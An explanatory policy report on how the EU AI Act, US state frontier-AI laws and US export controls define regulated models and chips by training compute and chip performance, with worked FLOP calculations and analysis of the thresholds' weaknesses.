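None of the other rules in the table includes a lower threshold for biological models. A model that generates only DNA sequences does not produce language, so it does not meet the EU's indicator. It would probably not meet the states' requirement for broad training data either, however much compute its developer used. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary security oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced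 Artificial Intelligence*, but it did not establish formal licensing.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the total in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about two operations per parameter. The training software then compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. That takes about four more.

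Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 63 times the EU's lower threshold, so the model is very likely a general-purpose AI model if it generates text. It is below 10^25, so the EU does not presume systemic risk, and far below the 10^26 in the state laws. The developer would have to train the model on about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

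A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes out differently:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, which can bring it under some of the heaviest duties in the AI Act. In California, New York and Illinois it is not a frontier model, because its training used only 38% of the required operations, so it triggers none of those states' frontier duties. Its developer also would not have had to report it under the executive order's interim threshold.

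The formula suits dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Many large models send each token through only some of them, and using the full parameter count would then exaggerate the total. Developers can instead work from their hardware, with

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed actually used. The European Commission applies this to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

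Both methods give approximations, and the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25. Outsiders can use the first formula only if they know the model's size and the amount of training data, and the second only if they know about the chips. So compute does well on Schuett's precision requirement, except near the threshold, but it does well on the verification test mainly for developers.

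### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the breadth of its abilities, which a developer can't easily measure. The European Commission instead supplies an indicator based on both training compute and output. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text.

The Commission treats language as especially important because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce varied pictures. "Text" includes computer code here, although the Commission leaves code out of the rule on marking synthetic content. The difference makes sense because writing code is evidence of broad ability, even though people wouldn't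 mistake code for a news report.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from a recital that associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data. To convert this into compute, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and did not closely track the number of parameters. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while one with 600 million exceeded it because its developer had used about eleven times as much data.

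Some large models fall outside the definition despite their compute. The Commission gives examples that each take 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold:

- models that only transcribe speech, or only read text aloud
- models that only sharpen images or fill in their damaged parts
- models that only compose music from written prompts and lyrics
- a sound-effects model that can also speak, but so badly that it loses the thread of a short conversation
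- models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate weather or other physical systems

The chess and weather models fail the indicator anyway, because they don't generate the kind of output it requires. The others meet it, at least formally, but are excluded because they are narrow.

A model below the 10^23 FLOP indicator can also count as general-purpose if it is in fact general. This brings the test closer to what the Act is about and should keep the definition useful as small models improve. It also makes the definition somewhat less certain, because a company with a capable model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP can't rely on the compute figure alone, and the Commission has not set a score or a list of tasks that would show whether the model is general enough. The Commission may use benchmarks for this in the future.

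A model counts as being on the EU market whether its developer offers it as a download, through an online service or inside a phone app. If the developer builds the model into its own chatbot, the duties for models still apply, along with those for systems.

### Versions and dates of the EU guidelines

Commentaries on these guidelines differ on dates and details, partly because they describe different versions. The European Commission consulted the public on a proposal from April 22 to May 22, 2025, and showed member states a later version on June 30. The Commission's page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives July 18, 2025 as the publication date. Alongside the guidelines, the Commission issued a communication approving the content of the "draft", though the July text is less provisional than that word suggests. The page now offers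 the guidelines in all 24 official EU languages.

The consultation proposed a lower threshold, based partly on models that academic groups and non-profits had trained for research. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that such models did not represent what the Act should cover. An article that gives a lower number is probably describing the consultation. The July text also has faulty cross-references. For example, it cites paragraph 60 for a rule on modified models that is in paragraph 63.

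The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine developers started on August 2, 2026. These duties are separate from the February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

### What counts towards the total

The six-times formula gives the compute for one long training run, but developers do much more to a model. They fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They may also have another model write training data, called synthetic data, or merge several models by combining their weights.

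The European Commission counts compute differently for its two tests. For the 10^23 test, developers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, they count nearly all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

| Compute used for | EU, towards 10^25 | SB 53, towards 10^26 |
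|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that a developer merges | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
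| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The EU total includes the compute used to generate discarded data, because the developer needed that data to find the good examples. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, a model's failed attempts during reinforcement learning should count too. SB 53 doesn't settle whether compute for synthetic data counts, because it lists what the total "shall include" without excluding anything else. The reading chosen might therefore determine whether a developer near 10^26 crosses the threshold.

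Suppose a developer merges two separately trained models by averaging their weights, and each model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The averaging needs almost no computation, but the EU adds the totals of both models, which gives 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The merged model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, although neither of the two models was. If both began as copies of one original, it is unclear whether the original training run counts once or twice.

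Distillation has the opposite effect. Suppose a company has the 405-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens, and uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is just under the EU's lower threshold. Writing the tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each one, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in all. That counts only towards the 10^25 test, and only if the data stays private. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the large model doesn't count at all. The distilled model therefore misses both thresholds, and the EU can reach it only through its actual abilities.

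Whether a distilled model inherits the original's status may depend on who distils it. The Commission takes a broad view of a model's "lifecycle", which includes whatever the original developer does to the model after the main training run. It names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a developer distils its own model, the small version may therefore inherit the large one's status.

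New York's definition of a frontier model originally included models distilled from one if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), which was written before the law was amended. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed this rule, along with a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million. A distilled model now counts only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations, which is very unlikely for small models. Without the $100 million requirement, smaller developers will also be able to reach the threshold as chips get cheaper.

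### When another company modifies a model

Anyone can download some large models and train them further, so a rule has to define when someone who does this takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

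For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, one third of 6.3 × 10^24. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion operations, so a company would have to train the model on 5 trillion further tokens to reach it. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training on 5.2 trillion further tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

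A company that exceeds the limit for modifications becomes the provider of the modified model, though its documentation and copyright duties cover only what it changed. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties that apply to such models. A company can also create a systemic-risk model by modifying one that was below the threshold. If it uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 70-billion-parameter model, the EU's rule on reusing existing weights appears to add the original compute, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

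If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model posed systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it didn't. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this lowers the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. A business that builds on other people's models therefore has a good reason to choose ones whose developers publish their training compute.

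Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes how the one-third rule was softened. Under an earlier version, anyone whose modification met the threshold automatically became the provider, while the later version treats the threshold as an "indicative criterion". The softer wording is sensible because compute is only a rough guide to how much a modification matters. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can take very little training, yet it may change the risk more than training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

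The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this is close to the EU's limit of one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27, the EU's limit rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 and covered much smaller changes.

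SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. When a developer keeps training its own model, it adds the new compute to the old, and the model becomes a frontier model once the total passes 10^26 operations. The law is less clear when a different company does the later training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has used that much, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer. A court might instead count the first company's compute toward the second company's total. Under the EU's rule, the second company exceeds the threshold for modifications, because 3 × 10^25 is more than a third of 8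 × 10^25.

Under the same reading, a small company that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 does not become a frontier developer, because it has used almost none of that compute itself. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have stated explicitly that an unaffiliated modifier is a frontier developer if it meets the definition with respect to the modified version, and that the original developer is not responsible for that version. The enacted law contains neither provision. It also omits California's reference to the compute that a person "has used", so its wording gives less protection to a small company that fine-tunes a frontier model.

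## Whether training compute still indicates what a model can do

The argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more compute are more capable, that more capable models are more dangerous, and that a threshold therefore separates the models that need regulating from those that don't. The first two claims can be true on average while the third is false, because models close to the threshold may not follow the average trend.

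Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the best available metric for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk and developers can measure it cheaply before a model is finished. But they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, and then to use tests of the model to determine which precautions its developer must take.

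In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker called the thresholds that governments had adopted shortsighted and likely to fail. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view as being that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Hooker recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

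Both positions treat compute as an imperfect signal that needs to be combined with others. They disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models get examined at all. If a compute filter flags a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be examined. Hooker's criticism is therefore most serious if such misses are common.

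### How closely capability follows compute

The research organisation Epoch AI has evidence on the first claim. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The estimates come from a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch checked the method by hiding the compute of some known models, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

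That is a close relationship for a quantity that varies by factors of thousands, but some of Epoch's checks show that it is less reassuring for anyone who has to set a threshold.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Compute suggested by its scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
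| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The two models in the middle fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but scored like models above it. Epoch fitted its curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The check therefore shows that capability rises with compute among models of roughly one generation, but not whether this holds over several years.

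The second claim, that more capable models are more dangerous, depends on what the capability is. Epoch found no publicly disclosed model in biology, audio or game playing above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it thinks the video generators Sora and Veo probably exceed it. The threshold therefore probably covers some video generators but no specialised biology models, even though help with designing a pathogen is a graver danger than the deception a video generator makes possible. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for biological models. Compute is a better guide to risk among general language models than across different kinds of model.

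### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

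If h is the number of months in which the requirement halves, a capability that took C₀ at the start takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 at the end of 2023. The table projects how much compute would match the performance of a 10^25 model from that time.

| Halving time | December 2026 (36 months) | December 2028 (60 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
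| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

On the middle estimate, a developer can now match that model with less than a twentieth of the compute. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from about $11 million to about $500,000. By the end of 2028, matching it would take less than 10^23 FLOP, below even the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model.

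The direction of this projected trend is much more certain than its speed. The projection may be too fast for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains experimentally and found that much of the improvement depended on scale. Most of it came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which gains a larger advantage over its predecessor as compute increases. They concluded that small models had progressed far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

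### A distilled model with published figures

Distillation can lower the requirement much more abruptly. The distilled model in the earlier calculation, trained from scratch on a larger model's output, needed only 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but that figure doesn't show how capable such a model would be. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published enough information to work through a real case.

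R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token through 37 billion of its parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and used them to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose original training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them took

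6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP,

or less than 0.03% of what Meta had already spent. The scores below come from DeepSeek's paper, and the compute figures for the two American models from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
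| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 16.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The distilled model used about a fiftieth of GPT-4o's training compute, yet it equalled GPT-4o in science and scored far higher in mathematics. A threshold at 10^25 covers the two models with the lowest mathematics scores and misses the two with the highest. Newer models have long since overtaken all four, but the comparison still shows that a model trained with less compute can score higher.

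The comparison makes distillation look more effective than it is, for two reasons. First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well ahead of the distilled model in science, which suggests that a small model can copy a way of solving problems more easily than it can copy broad knowledge. Second, both DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which the two American models did not normally do, so part of the DeepSeek models' lead came from compute used when the models ran.

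Under the EU's rules, the distilled model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. Its total training compute stays close to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP because R1's training doesn't count toward it. DeepSeek's fine-tuning also used far less compute than the one-third limit for modifications, which is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for this model.

A defender of thresholds could reply that a distilled model needs a teacher. If the rules cover the large model, regulators learn about its dangerous abilities before smaller copies spread, and the threshold has worked as a first filter. This is a good argument when the teacher is above the threshold, but R1, the most capable of the four models, was below it. Its main training run used only a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU's presumption.

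### Capability bought when the model runs

Users can get better answers by using more inference compute. They can let the model reason longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and choose among the results.

DeepSeek's figures include an example. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% on the mathematics test when it gave single answers. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, it scored 80.0%. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, 64 of them take

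64 × 10,000 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.0 × 10^16 FLOP.

One H100 chip could do this in about 21 seconds at the rate the European Commission assumes for training. GPT-4o gained much less from the same procedure, rising from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra inference compute mostly amplifies an ability that training has already produced.

Repeated attempts help even more when software can check the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

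1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts. The real chance would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts are still a worry for computer security, because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. They matter less for tasks such as persuasive writing, where nothing automatically identifies the best attempt.

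Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference. Only the last needs no additional training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. DeepSeek's results suggest that this ratio would vary greatly between tasks.

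None of the threshold regimes that Ansari examined, in the EU, the United States and the UK, attaches a duty to inference compute. The obvious remedy is a second threshold for inference, but it is hard to see what it should count. The total across all users mainly measures popularity, so a homework helper with millions of users would exceed almost any limit. The amount used on one task is a better measure of the ability behind that task, but a task that takes 21 seconds on one chip uses far too little compute for a regulator to notice.

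Ansari's taxonomy, dated September 2026, rates twenty other mechanisms for governing inference, which monitor how people run models, verify what providers say about them, or enforce limits. For fifteen of these, commercial technology already exists at a major provider. The rating records only that the technology exists, and most of the mechanisms rely on a cooperative provider. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model, although controls on a provider's platform can survive it.

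The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings cover commercial services, so they are of little help in assessing a company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines. Ansari reaches a conclusion close to Heim and Koessler's, that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models to look at first but cannot govern what happens after training.

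### Too many models above the line

Better algorithms, distillation and inference compute all cause a fixed training-compute threshold to miss capable models. But as training runs grow, ordinary models eventually exceed a threshold that only the most advanced models once did.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries and names 22 more that might belong. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

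Almost no AI models had exceeded the American states' threshold of 10^26 by early 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first model in its data to do so. Epoch also projected how many models would exceed the threshold under a median scenario and two more extreme ones.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Slow growth | Median | Fast growth |
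|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time, so the true totals could be higher. They count training runs rather than product names, which fits the EU's broad view of a model's lifecycle fairly well.

The current counts are also less certain than they look. Epoch gives a high-precision estimate for only nine of its 33 models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

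Over-inclusion probably does companies little harm. A company that can spend $11 million on a training run can probably afford some documentation and testing, and the EU lets it argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That argument should now be easy to win for a model just above 10^25. But the Commission has to decide each case, and if it had a few hundred such models to consider, it would have less time for the few that are really new.

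One solution is a relative threshold, set at some fraction of the largest training run so far. Epoch's median scenario has about 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a much more manageable number than 235. The drawback is that a developer may not know in advance whether a planned run will exceed the threshold, because that depends on what competitors do, and companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret.

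### Should a threshold go up or down?

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to identify. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold for the most advanced models has to rise steeply, but a threshold for models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, because reaching that ability takes less compute every year.

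According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, raising the EU's training-compute threshold would reduce the number of models covered and suit the EU's efforts to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would acknowledge that DeepSeek had shown capable models can be built with less compute. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the EU's approach, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

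The thresholds should rise under the laws' own terms, because the AI Act's presumption concerns capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and SB 53 is about models at the frontier. This focus is sensible because people understand the dangers of the newest models least. But each increase exempts models that were at the frontier a year or two earlier and are no less dangerous than they were then. If one of them could help a novice make a weapon, it still can. A single threshold therefore can't track both the frontier and a fixed level of danger. Raising it is safe only if testing has shown that the older models are harmless, or if other rules deal with the harm they can do.

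### Who can change the numbers

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advised policymakers to provide ways to update the values, and to replace the metric itself if it stops working. Existing rules differ a good deal in how easy either change is.

| Number | Who can change it | How |
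|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | A delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time |
| EU, 10^23 FLOP and the one-third rule | European Commission | New guidelines, which need no vote |
| California, 10^26 operations | Legislature and governor | A new statute, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |

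California's first set of recommendations is due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature acted on them in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. At Epoch's rate of growth, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 4.6 between those dates, compared with about 1.5 during the three months that the Parliament and Council have to consider a delegated act.

However, a quick procedure helps only if officials use it, and legislatures sometimes act quickly too. New York amended its definition of a frontier model about three months after the original law was signed, because the governor had negotiated the changes as part of the agreement to sign it.

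Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds, including the 10^25 figure, when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The Commission has said it could change the number or add thresholds. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the Act contains no formula or deadline that would force the decision.

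Pressure to change the threshold dates back at least to the summer of 2025. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

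In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission uses to designate models below the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

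The review has produced no visible change, and companies face fines under a threshold that negotiators chose three years ago. The EU's package of amendments to the AI Act left the number alone, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still has 10^25. No delegated act changing it had appeared by early December. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of a November 23 meeting of its independent experts, lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the topics discussed, but not the threshold.

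## Export controls: definitions by chip performance and access to computing power

Export controls limit who can get the chips that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, wants to stop AI from improving China's weapons, military planning and surveillance. Its main rules define which chips need a licence for export to certain countries or customers, and do not depend on a definition of AI.

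Defining controls by chip performance is practical because an engineer can measure a chip before it leaves the country, while export officials cannot predict what a model trained on it will produce. Ansari notes that computing power is also detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity, and excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Very few companies can make an advanced chip, but anyone who obtains an algorithm or a file of weights can copy it.

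Defining hardware also avoids arguments about what AI is. In November 2026, BIS replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in line with Executive Order 14434, as a footnote in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. The new name did not change which chips the controls cover, because the controls are based on measurements. Had they been based on the meaning of "AI", the change would have led to legal disputes about which systems count as superintelligent.

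### Processing performance and density

BIS has used two measures since October 2023. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying each speed by its bit length makes the two speeds comparable. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

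Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (Its advertising often gives twice that, by counting a shortcut that skips zeros, but TPP excludes the shortcut.) The chip's area is 814 mm², so

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and density = 15,800 / 814 ≈ 19.4.

The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, reportedly manages 148 trillion such operations on silicon of the same size:

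TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets limits for two groups of chips. A chip belongs to a group if it meets either of that group's conditions.

| Group | One condition | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

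The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit. The H20 meets none of the conditions for control. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2, the level that would have put it in the less powerful group.

BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips to match a restricted one. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, well below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so the rule would cover all eight. With ten chips, each would have a TPP just under 1,600 and the rule would cover none of them, although connecting more chips makes training less efficient.

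### The A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090

The October 2022 limits, by contrast, applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP, which measures arithmetic speed, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Communication matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. But a chip that fell below either threshold was not covered.

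Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Both versions did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 limits? | Covered by 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
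| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 8.7 | about 64 | No | Yes |

The slower connections were a nuisance rather than a barrier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS acknowledged in a 2023 document that chips outside the first limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped connection speed from the definition, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS told one commenter in the same 2023 document that it was keeping connection speed, but the new limits do not include it. The new definition covered the A800 and H800.

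Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fast connections and slow arithmetic. Its memory was also faster than the H100's, at about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. A language model must read its weights from memory to write each token. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, one reading takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The H20 could therefore write faster for a single user, even though its TPP was only 15% of the H100's. TPP is a reasonable proxy for a chip's usefulness in training, but a poor one for how well it runs a finished model.

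The density limit also encourages companies to use more silicon than a chip's performance requires. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 mm² of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 complies because it is a very large chip with much of its arithmetic capacity missing or switched off.

The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card. BIS exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so the rule covered it, although a special exception let exporters sell such cards to China after notifying BIS. Nvidia soon introduced a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

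BIS wrote the exemption so that the controls would not "increasingly control" ordinary chips. A fixed TPP ceiling of 4,800 cannot prevent that for long, because gaming cards get faster with each generation. The 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and Nvidia made a slower version of it for China too.

The 2022 definition failed because Nvidia could design chips that fell just below it and kept nearly everything that mattered. Nvidia designed below the 2023 definition too, but a buyer needs almost seven of the resulting H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. If the aim was to make training harder, a company that complies by selling much slower chips is doing what the rule intended. The more serious fault was that BIS measured how useful a chip was for training when running models was becoming more important.

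### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped connection speed as a criterion eighteen months earlier and now brought it back through a letter to one company. In July the government changed course and said it would grant licences for the H20.

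A larger change came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the test now covers memory too.

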